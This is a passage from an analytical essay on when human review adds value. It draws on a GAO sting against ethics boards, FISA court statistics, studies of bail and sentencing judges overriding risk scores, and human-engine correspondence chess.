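A planted case, which is a proposal that investigators submit knowing it is bad, removes the main uncertainty in an approval rate. If the reviewer approves it, neither good proposals nor anticipated reaction can explain the approval. The investigators also see every change she asks for, so they know whether bargaining made the proposal safe. If they submit many planted cases, the share she stops is an estimate of how often she would catch a bad proposal.

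The GAO ran such a test in 2008 and 2009, and Kutz (2009) described the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" in official guidance. The investigators sent the protocol to three private boards, chosen because they required little initial paperwork.

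One board, which ProPublica later identified as the Colorado company Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast's meeting minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale, and Coast accepted this as a reason to skip any further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. Coast asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, but it never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

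One of the other two boards asked for the results of the animal tests, and the second asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. The investigators couldn't provide either and withdrew both submissions. A member of one of these boards later called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Two of the three boards had examined the science closely enough to stop the study, so they were not rubber-stamping in general. But none of the three questioned the researcher's forged licence or invented career.

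Three boards are too few to estimate how common Coast's conduct was. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, one approval in three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The test is much better evidence about Coast itself. Coast had approved trials for major drug companies and advertised a "triple check" for quality, but neither fact was a sign that it would approve this protocol. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced within weeks of the hearing that it would close.

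The GAO found a clearer case of rubber-stamping when it tested the Department of Health and Human Services. Institutions that want federal money for research on people need the department to approve their written promise to follow the rules. The investigators applied in the name of the fake company and listed a fake ethics board as its reviewer, and the department approved the application. Three employees handled about 300 applications and 300 board registrations a month. They could reject incomplete forms, but officials told the GAO that the department did not check whether the information was true.

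The officials thought fraud would probably come to light later, when an applicant sought funding. Staff at one of the boards that stopped the fake study said the department's approval had made the company look credible. Each reviewer relied on another to do the checking. Aghion and Tirole describe this problem among several principals who share the benefits of checking.

An approval rate can be high because careless applicants have found a lenient board, which is the reverse of anticipated reaction. Applicants who can choose their reviewer may not need to deceive anyone. When the GAO advertised its fake board with the words "Fast Approval!", a real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired.

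### A court that mostly hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may wiretap or search people they suspect of spying or terrorism. Eleven federal judges serve on it. Government lawyers argue for the surveillance, and the target normally doesn't know about the case. The judges depend on the government for most of their facts, much as an ethics board depends on the researcher it reviews.

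For years, the Attorney General's statistics put the court's approval rate above 99 per cent. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told Congress that this figure covered only final applications. His *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013) and an earlier letter enclosed with it describe the earlier stages of review. The government usually submits a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff looks for weaknesses, often telephones the government with questions and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then pass the judge's preliminary view to the government, which can add facts, accept conditions, ask for a hearing or drop the request.

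Walton reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters between July and September 2013. He added that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". He also noted that judges had refused only five of 13,593 ordinary criminal wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. This comparison shows that the surveillance court was not unusually generous, but it can't show that either kind of judge was strict.

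Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, took Walton's figure as proof that the court was no rubber stamp, according to Vote Smart's *FISA Court* (2013). Steve Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO that the number was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was pushing back on. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed to Walton's statement that court staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week. Such frequent meetings could reflect hard questioning or too close a relationship. Walton also wrote in his letter that they met only once or twice a month in quieter periods.

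The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the courts to publish their own count, which includes drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the judge would not approve them. The Department of Justice (2026) reported both official counts for 2025, and they differ widely. By the department's count, the government filed 254 final applications and the court modified the proposed orders in eight, or 3 per cent. By the courts' count, judges received 257 proposals. They granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so they changed or refused something in 39 per cent of cases.

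In 2024, the equivalent figure for the same kinds of surveillance was 26 per cent (79 of the 307 applications the court decided), according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The court may have become stricter in 2025, or the government's drafts may have become worse, but we can't tell which from the counts. In March 2026, James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, said that the court required changes to about 20 per cent of applications (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). That is close to the share of modified orders in 2024 and well below the 2025 share.

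Vladeck's objection still applies to most of these changes. The courts count an order as modified if the judge shortens the surveillance, redefines the target or merely adds a duty to report back, and they don't publish separate numbers for each. Partial denials are more informative, because the judge refused some targets, places or methods. Together with the three full denials, they make up 7 per cent of the 2025 proposals. This is fairly good evidence that the judges' examination can end in refusal, but it doesn't show how many applications they should have refused.

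The 2015 law also requires the court's judges to appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to the broad programme known as Section 702. The courts made seven appointments that year, involving five people, compared with 352 applications. The advisers can challenge the government's reading of the law, but in a routine case, which usually depends on facts about one person, the judge still hears only from the government.

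Section 702 limits what the modification rate can show, because the court approves rules for choosing foreign targets and agencies then choose the targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 349,823 such targets in 2025. Individual electronic surveillance orders covered fewer than a thousand people, so a judge who carefully examined every individual application would still see almost none of the people under surveillance.

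The court's opinions might settle more of the argument than its statistics, but the public can't always read them. A critical commentary, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, cites press reports that the court, in an undisclosed 2026 ruling, criticised agencies for searching Americans' messages without logging the searches. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, wrote in September that the government was almost two weeks late in declassifying a potentially damning opinion. A court that criticises the government this way is not simply approving what it sees, but without the text, outsiders can't tell how serious the violations were or what the court did about them.

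### Observations that would separate review from rubber-stamping

Each of these would be more informative than another year of approval rates:

- The reviewer stops planted proposals with serious flaws and approves planted proposals that are sound. The sound ones matter because a board that refused everything would also catch every bad proposal. Planted cases may have a second use in keeping reviewers alert.
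- Worse proposals attract more objections. If a board asks every applicant for the same change, its objections say little about what it has read.
- Independent readers who don't know which draft came first find the approved version safer or clearer than the original.
- The reviewer asks for evidence that could sink the proposal, such as the results of animal tests, and checks important claims against an outside record.
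- Outsiders who examine a random sample of approved proposals find few that they would have refused.
- Researchers can name studies that they changed or dropped because they expected a refusal, and those studies turn out to have been dangerous or badly designed.

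## When overriding a more accurate judge helps

A reviewer who examines every proposal can still do harm by refusing the wrong ones. Override value measures the difference her overrides make compared with always following the recommendation. If it is negative, the people affected would have been better off if she had approved every proposal.

### More than half of the disagreements

Override value depends only on disagreements, because the outcome is the same either way when the reviewer agrees with the recommendation. Take a question with two possible answers, where either kind of mistake costs the same amount, *s*. In each disagreement, exactly one side is right. If the reviewer is right in a share *q* of the disagreements in which she overrides, each override avoids a loss of *s* with probability *q* and causes one with probability 1 − *q*. Her average gain per override is

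*qs* − (1 − *q*)*s* = (2*q* − 1)*s*

This is positive only if *q* is more than a half. (If one mistake is worse than the other, the threshold moves.)

Now suppose a system is right in 95 per cent of cases and the reviewer in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 0.76 | 0.19 |
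| System wrong | 0.04 | 0.01 |

They disagree in 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23 of cases. The reviewer is right in 0.04 of all cases, or about 17 per cent of the disagreements, which is far below half. If she overrides every time they disagree, in 1,000 cases she corrects 40 errors and adds 190. Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 80 per cent, which is her own accuracy, because her answer is always the final one.

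As the system improves, the reviewer is right in a smaller share of their disagreements. If the system were right 99 per cent of the time, she would be right in only 4 per cent of them. These figures also assume that her errors are independent of the system's, which is generous because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for her too. If she also misjudged half of the cases that the 95 per cent accurate system gets wrong, she would be right in 12.5 per cent of disagreements instead of 17 per cent.

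### The broken leg

The reviewer can do much better if she has relevant information that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts, with 90 per cent probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no entry for broken legs, so you should ignore its prediction.

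You can be right about this visit without being good at predicting cinema visits in general. Whether to override the formula depends on how often it is right when you know about a broken leg, and you can learn almost nothing about that from its high average accuracy.

Suppose the 95 per cent system decides 1,000 cases, and in 20 of them the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the system lacks. The system is right in only two of those 20. If she overrides it in those cases and no others, she corrects 18 errors and adds two, raising the number of right decisions from 950 to 966. On her own, she would get only 800 right.

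But the reviewer may also see exceptions that aren't there. In the other 980 cases the system is right about 97 per cent of the time, so nearly every override there replaces a right decision with a wrong one. About 17 of these overrides would cancel the whole gain from catching every real exception.

So private information can make override value positive, but only if the reviewer can tell which facts are strong enough to justify an override. The best evidence on whether actual reviewers can do this comes from bail courts.

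### Measuring the overrides of bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how much bail judges gain or lose by departing from a risk score. Their data come from a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. In a 2022 draft, they describe 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

The tool is a checklist that gives points for things like the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges, and turns the total into a recommendation to release or detain. The judge sees the recommendation and the facts behind it. She also hears things the score leaves out, such as what the defence lawyer says about the defendant's ties to the community. By law, she may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The study calls either one misconduct.

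The judges overrode the tool in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

To evaluate these overrides, we need to know what would have happened if the judges had followed the tool. But when a judge detains someone the tool would have released, we can't observe whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Angelova and colleagues address this problem in four steps.

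1. They hold the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 85 per cent of defendants, they compare her with the tool releasing the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides only because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, but ranks defendants as the tool does, would have the same misconduct rate as the tool. Any gap comes from *whom* she releases.
2. They use the way the court assigns judges. Judges work rotating shifts in a court that never closes, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance who comes before which judge. The judges therefore face groups of roughly equal average risk.
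3. They estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below a given score went free. A judge who released all of those people would reveal that rate directly. No judge is quite that lenient, so the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, and extend the line to 100 per cent.
4. They repeat this for a range of scores. The result is an estimate of the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate in the data, and they can then set each judge against it.

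### Most judges lose, a few gain

In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues compare the judges with the tool releasing the same share of defendants. They estimate that the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points of misconduct on average, which is 15 per cent of the average misconduct rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better, and the 2025 version reports the same split. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants to release at random.

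The finding depends on extending the lines in step 3, because we don't know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If we assume nothing about their behaviour, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Some judges release more than 95 per cent of defendants, so the lines don't have to extend very far. The 2023 paper also reports similar results from several other methods, including one that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest.

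The average loss is precisely estimated, with a standard error of 0.4 points in the 2022 draft. The shares of judges are less certain. The estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share who beat it could be anywhere from close to zero to a fifth. The study's most quotable result, that most judges did worse than random release, has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from around 40 per cent to nearly all of them.

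The 2022 draft adds that the city could have achieved a lower misconduct *rate* by releasing everyone. Among the people judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if all defendants had gone free. That gap is only about as large as the standard error. Total misconduct would have risen, because judges were releasing 83 per cent of defendants and some of the other 17 per cent would have committed misconduct too. A better comparison keeps the number of releases the same. By the draft's estimate, following the tool would then have prevented about 300 missed court dates and new arrests a year.

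### What the better judges knew

The judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, so neither seniority nor override rate would have identified them. However, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to lie in how the judges used private information, meaning anything the tool didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each group's release decisions from only the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so their private information helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which means that their private information made their decisions less accurate.

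Some of that information was irrelevant. After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk people. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the working paper, shows their release rate about 12 points lower two work periods later. The better judges showed no such drop. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state.

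In a survey about when they impose money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail. This slightly complicates the comparison, because some of them may have prevented misconduct through useful conditions as well as predicting it. The 2023 paper calls its evidence on these mechanisms suggestive, which seems right for a group that may contain only about six judges.

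Taking the right to override away from every judge would lower misconduct at the same release rate, but it would also lose the judgment of the few who improve on the tool. Policymakers could instead allow overrides only by judges with a good record, though that record is hard to compile. Compiling this one took three and a half years of cases and a good deal of statistics, and it is less reliable for individual judges than for the group.

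### A better tool without deference

The bail study supports premise 2 of the erosion argument, that most overrides are mistakes once the tool is better, at least in the sense that most judges' overrides made outcomes worse on balance. It gives much less support to premise 3. The city began supplying risk scores in the mid-2000s, and more than ten years later its judges were still rejecting over half of the tool's recommendations to detain.

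The judges did respond to the tool, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detain. But they still overrode it, even though it outperformed nine judges in ten. The study doesn't compare override rates from year to year, so it can't rule out a decline, though any decline was very slow.

One likely reason is that the judges couldn't see that the tool was more accurate than they were. Premise 1 requires it to be *visibly* more accurate. A judge who detains someone needlessly never finds out, and most people she releases against the tool's advice will do nothing wrong, even when the tool has ranked them correctly. Chess players lose games when they ignore the engine, but a bail judge could go a whole career without comparable feedback. In Virginia's felony courts, which also use a risk score, judges get only a number that ranks defendants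 against one another, not a probability.

Deference can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. In Kentucky, a recommendation may partly shield judges from blame, and Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations there raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

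### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent felony sentencing statewide in 2002. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their stay. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a box on the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, known as diversion. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies what judges did with the scores.

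Judges followed this advice in only 44 per cent of cases, according to the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper. Both the diversion and the ordinary sentence complied with the state's guidelines, so a judge who turned down the diversion didn't have to explain why. Judges did not always make these decisions alone, since most felony cases end in guilty pleas and prosecutors shape many of the sentences.

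The score still had some influence. Defendants just above the cut-off, who got no recommendation for diversion, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as advice to be tougher, so leniency for some defendants came with harsher sentences for others. The published version reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

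The 2019 version also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges did not find them useful. The erosion argument predicts the opposite. The abstract of the 2024 version no longer mentions the decline, so I would not rely much on this finding alone. But a statewide survey cited in the 2019 version points the same way. Only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and 38 per cent said they relied primarily on judicial experience.

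That judge may have had a point about this tool. In the appendix to the published paper, Stevenson and Doleac tested it on pairs of offenders, one who was convicted of a new felony within three years of release and one who wasn't. The tool gave the higher score to the first about 58 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. A more elaborate model with more data reached only 59 per cent, so the difficulty lay in telling these offenders apart rather than in the tool's design. Nobody has shown that the Virginia score was more accurate than the judges' own predictions, and Stevenson and Doleac say it is unclear how much it added to what judges already knew.

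Virginia's judges may have been right to be unimpressed by their tool. That makes Virginia a weaker test of the erosion argument than the bail court, where judges kept overriding a tool that was better than most of them.

### Do judges want something the score doesn't measure?

A judge may depart from a risk score even when she agrees with it. Sentencing law lets her consider what an offender deserves and whether he might reform, as well as how dangerous he is. She can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be wrong for him.

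Stevenson and Doleac find good evidence of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous spells in prison or jail. Yet defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Women and unemployed people were also more likely to receive it. In the 2019 version of the paper, a separate risk model did not predict when judges would depart from the score, so the judges don't seem to have been correcting the score's estimates of risk.

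In the 2019 simulations, following the tool strictly would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual increase of 4 points. According to the published version, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

Whether an override helps depends on which outcomes you count. Suppose judges keep 100 young offenders out of prison against the tool's advice, and ten of them commit felonies that prison would have prevented. The overrides did harm if you count only felonies, but they may well have been worthwhile if you also care about the other 90, who would have been locked up for crimes they weren't going to commit. No risk score can settle that, because it depends on how much freedom is worth compared with safety. With a better score, a judge could estimate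 more accurately how many felonies her leniency allows, but she would have no reason to become less lenient if her estimate was already about right.

The reply has limits even for sentencing, because a pattern in the overrides shows that judges are responding to something other than risk, but not that their reasons are legitimate. Among higher-risk defendants in Virginia, for example, black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to receive diversion than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences, and few people would defend that disparity as an alternative aim of sentencing.

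It is weaker still for bail, where the law allows only one aim. Judges might pursue other aims anyway, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too. If so, studies that treat every such release as a prediction error overstate how badly judges predict. For example, a judge who deliberately released single parents despite a higher risk would look unskilled in Angelova and colleagues' comparison.

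But they tested several versions of this explanation and found little support for it. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. The results also held among defendants of similar age, which is evidence against leniency towards the young as the main cause. In the 2022 draft, the weaker judges did worse than the tool on both racial fairness and accuracy, so they weren't giving up accuracy to be fairer. No sensible aim explains why a judge would detain more people after hearing about a stranger's crime.

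I think the two studies undermine premise 3 in different ways. Many Virginia judges had reasons to depart from the score, and better predictions would not remove those reasons. Most of the bail judges lacked good reasons but kept overriding, probably because nothing in their work showed them the harm.

### Evidence from other settings

The same pattern appears outside the courts. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better, but adding the AI tended to help when the person was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

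This fits the disagreement calculation. A person who is better than the system overall will usually also be right in most disagreements, so her overrides tend to help. The meta-analysis is now largely outdated as a guide to what AI can do, because its experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023 and used older systems. If newer systems are further ahead of their users on a task, the calculation gives less reason to expect unselective overrides to help. It doesn't show whether users have become better at choosing when to override.

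An average over experiments also hides the variation that the bail study found. An earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) counted individual results instead. The assisted human did best in 16 of the 53 articles that reported all three comparisons, which is a minority but too many to conclude that a person can never add anything to a system.

Angelova and colleagues cite field studies with mixed results. Hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. Patients' responses to treatment gave no measurable justification for most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. AI predictions improved radiologists' accuracy on average only when the radiologists also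 had contextual information about the patient.

The most encouraging case for the reviewer comes from a child-maltreatment hotline, where De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that call workers were more likely to override a risk score when the system had calculated it incorrectly. A worker who habitually accepted every score would have accepted the faulty ones too.

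## The human final say in engine-assisted chess

Chess gives players the feedback that bail judges lack, because a bad move against a strong opponent loses the game. In International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) tournaments, players normally have 30 to 60 days for every ten moves. They may consult engines, databases of past games, and *tablebases*, which give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The player reviews the engine's recommended move and overrides it by playing a different one.

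As premise 1 requires, engines are visibly better than people, and have been for about two decades. The program Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, a year later. According to Focus' *Як комп"ютери остаточно перемогли людей і до чого тут українські шахісти*, no human has won on even terms since. Unaided champions still make mistakes that an engine would catch. Hindustan Times' *From D Gukesh to Anatoly Karpov* describes a title match in which the engines found no errors in the first four games. In the fifth, the champion, D Gukesh, blundered by going for a queen exchange when he only had to keep the position as it was.

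It is harder to tell whether a person still adds anything to the engine. Finding out would require comparing a person who uses an engine with the same engine playing alone.

### Human-engine teams from 1998 to 2017

Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played the first match of what he called *advanced chess*, in which both players consult a computer during the game. Each had an hour per game and used the engine Fritz 5. The six-game match ended 3–3. Both men had the same help, so we can't infer how either would have done against Fritz alone.

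Freestyle chess tournaments allow any mix of humans and machines. Two American amateurs playing as ZackS won the PAL/CSS freestyle tournament in 2005, surprising many who had expected the grandmasters to do better. The amateurs' strength was in using chess software. Human-engine teams also won most of the later events in the series, although an entry built around Hydra won the second.

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen was among those who saw little advantage any more in adding a person to an engine. In 2017 Kasparov still thought that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest computers. That year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third. One tournament can't show that people made their engines worse, since the entrants may have had different hardware and software. But if people added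 a lot, one of their teams would probably have finished ahead of the best engine.

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied which skills matter in this kind of play, often called *centaur chess*. They found that engines replaced the skills that win ordinary games, but that players still differed in how well they worked with an engine. That ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to strength at ordinary chess. The evidence is suggestive, but it fits the ZackS result and resembles the bail study, in which experience did not distinguish the judges whose overrides helped. An institution that chooses reviewers for their subject expertise may therefore not get the people best at correcting a machine.

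### A title won by a slip

The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship in October 2022. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) contains the full table of results. Each of the 17 players played every other player once, for a total of 136 games. Edwards won two games and drew 14. Three other players had the same score, but he came first on a tiebreak that gives more credit for beating opponents who finish higher.

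Neither win owed much to his choice of moves. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he attributed one to a clerical error. The other came against Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of his 16 games. Those losses ended abruptly in satisfactory positions, so The Spectator concluded that Bock had forfeited nearly all of them. A contributor to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, ran a couple of the lost games through the engine Stockfish and found the final positions even.

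The clerical error must have been Miroslav Michalek's, since he was the only other player Edwards beat. Michalek finished half a point above the players Edwards's three rivals had beaten, and that difference alone put Edwards ahead on the tiebreak. If Michalek had entered the move he intended and drawn, Edwards would have finished half a point behind all three.

Excluding Bock's games, the other 16 players played 120 games and drew 116. One of the four decisive results came from Michalek's slip, which leaves three ordinary wins. The Spectator counted only one, so it may have had reasons to discount the other two.

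### The finals since then

The ICCF's 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and produced 126 draws and ten wins, according to Gian-Maria Tani's report to the ICCF congress, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All ten wins were awarded because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title. The 16 surviving players drew all 120 games against one another.

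In November 2023, after 55 draws and no wins, the chess programmer Uri Blass predicted in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move. Dronov died ten days after Blass's post.

The table compares four finals, using ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* for the earlier two.

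| Final | Years | Winning score out of 16 | Games won by the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–11 | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 9½ | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 8½ | 1 each, for ten champions |

In the 1960s, before engines mattered, Hans Berliner won the fifth final with 12 more wins than losses, so the decline since 2009 is part of a much longer one. The last drop, from three ordinary wins to none, could easily be chance. If the two finals had the same underlying rate of wins, all three would fall in the earlier one about one time in eight.

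Across the 32nd and 33rd finals, 24 of the 27 decisive games seem to have come from a death, forfeits or a mistyped move. A program that automatically entered the engine's first choice would have avoided all of these. But none of them came from a player deliberately rejecting the engine's advice, so they don't measure the value of letting players override it.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the ICCF could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. A final usually takes two years or more, so this one may well still be running. Tani proposed moving the 35th from late 2026 to 2027 for the same reason. However, entries to the higher classes of the ICCF's title-qualifying tournaments rose by 74.5 per cent in 2024, for reasons Tani could not explain, while entries to the lower classes fell.

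The ICCF has changed how it separates tied players. Its table for the 24th final has no column for the number of wins, but the tables for the 29th and 32nd put that number ahead of the older tiebreak. Counting wins first rewards players who take risks to win, but it couldn't separate the ten champions of the 33rd final, who all had one win and 15 draws. At the 2023 congress in Amsterdam, members considered another tiebreak proposal, which Edwards thought might encourage more competitive play. In one later event, the last tiebreak the ICCF lists favours the player with the lowest average rating at the start. A rule like that could have produced a single champion in 2025, but the choice would have depended on ratings set before play began.

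Correspondence players also compete at Chess 960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes opening databases much less useful. According to KSZGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), the 2026 final still needed an additional tiebreak, and forfeits on time had distorted the results.

### Does human steering still win games?

Edwards argues that correspondence players do more than pass on their engine's moves. He thinks engines calculate tactics superbly but plan poorly over the long term, especially when the pawns block one another and the position changes slowly. He therefore advises White to choose an opening that leads to such a position and keeps plenty of pieces on the board, even if the engine rates it as exactly equal. Forcing openings make it easy for the opponent's computer to find a draw. Edwards let his own computer find the draw as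 Black in three games of the final because his opponents had chosen forcing openings.

Edwards's best example is a game he won against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that began in 2017. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that appears to lose a knight, and engines rejected it even after days of analysis. Their analysis had missed a bishop sacrifice four moves later, which Edwards knew to look for because he had written a book about that kind of sacrifice. When he started the engine from the position after the sacrifice, it confirmed that White was winning. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, later reached the same position and missed the idea.

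This was a successful broken-leg override, because Edwards knew something that the engine's search had skipped. He proposed a move and had the engine check it, which reversed the usual roles of reviewer and reviewee, though he still had the final say.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards says that this win came before neural-network engines and that everything has changed since. Long manoeuvres in fixed structures may now be human players' main hope. He tried one in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov, and the game lasted 119 moves.

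He clearly overrode his engines on move ten, playing a move they rated poorly. He wanted to force one of Black's pawns down the board until he could break through on the other side. For long stretches, his engines gave a dozen or more moves the same evaluation, even after running for five days, and he chose among them according to his plan. By move 71 he had forced the pawn forward two squares in all. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a player to claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game ended in a draw.

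Edwards calls the game "the one that got away". He may have had winning chances, but his opponent held the position, and in the next final nobody managed an ordinary win by any method. So recent results at this level don't support the claim that human steering wins games.

They are less clear about whether it prevents losses. Edwards blames one defeat in the 32nd final on the loser's poor choice of defence, and he warns players not to indulge their favourite openings. He loves the Kan Sicilian but thinks it risks a loss in correspondence play. Part of his advice on openings is to defer more to engines and databases.

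Choosing among moves that the engine rates equally is also a very mild kind of override. It can reflect real judgment, as it did against Osipov, but the player gives up nothing by the engine's estimate. Blass expected finalists to play some moves that Stockfish doesn't suggest, after checking with Stockfish that they aren't mistakes. If most finalists do this, they still make choices, but only among moves that the engine doesn't rate as mistakes.

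### Limits of the chess evidence

Correspondence players keep the final say because the rules define the human as the player. The ICCF awards its titles to people, and engines have their own championships. The fact that humans still have this authority therefore doesn't show that it improves play, and a hospital or court has no comparable reason to keep a reviewer who adds nothing. A correspondence player also has to enter every move or lose on time, even if he only rubber-stamps the engine's choice, whereas the holder of a constitutional veto can leave it unused for decades.

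Chess also attracts people who enjoy checking. Premise 3 predicts that reviewers stop checking once the effort outweighs the likely benefit. According to The Spectator, Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, which he drew. His advice to aspiring grandmasters includes retiring from work and buying a generator so that power cuts don't interrupt the engine. An overworked bail judge has no such enthusiasm, whereas a chess player who finds the work pointless can stop entering tournaments.

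The engine is built to find winning moves and the player wants to win, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms their congruence is close to 1. Their goals differ slightly because engines look for the best move against strong replies, while the player is trying to beat a particular person. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had once handled it inaccurately. But an engine gains nothing by getting a bad move past the player. Chess therefore can't show how useful a less informed reviewer is when the reviewee has aims of its own, and those separate aims are the main reason for having an ethics board.

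Draws also hide differences in skill. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a player could choose moves slightly better or slightly worse than the engine's throughout a game and still score half a point, provided he made no serious mistake. The 120 draws of the 33rd final therefore don't show whether the players improved on their engines' choices or made them worse.

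Edwards challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw against correspondence grandmasters to prove it. This experiment would be useful, especially if the engine had the same hardware as the finalists and nobody chose its moves. If the engine drew every game, the finalists' judgment would look unnecessary for avoiding defeat. If it lost even a few games that the finalists would have drawn, Edwards would have a strong case that the human still matters.

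## Deference produced by blame, defaults and workload

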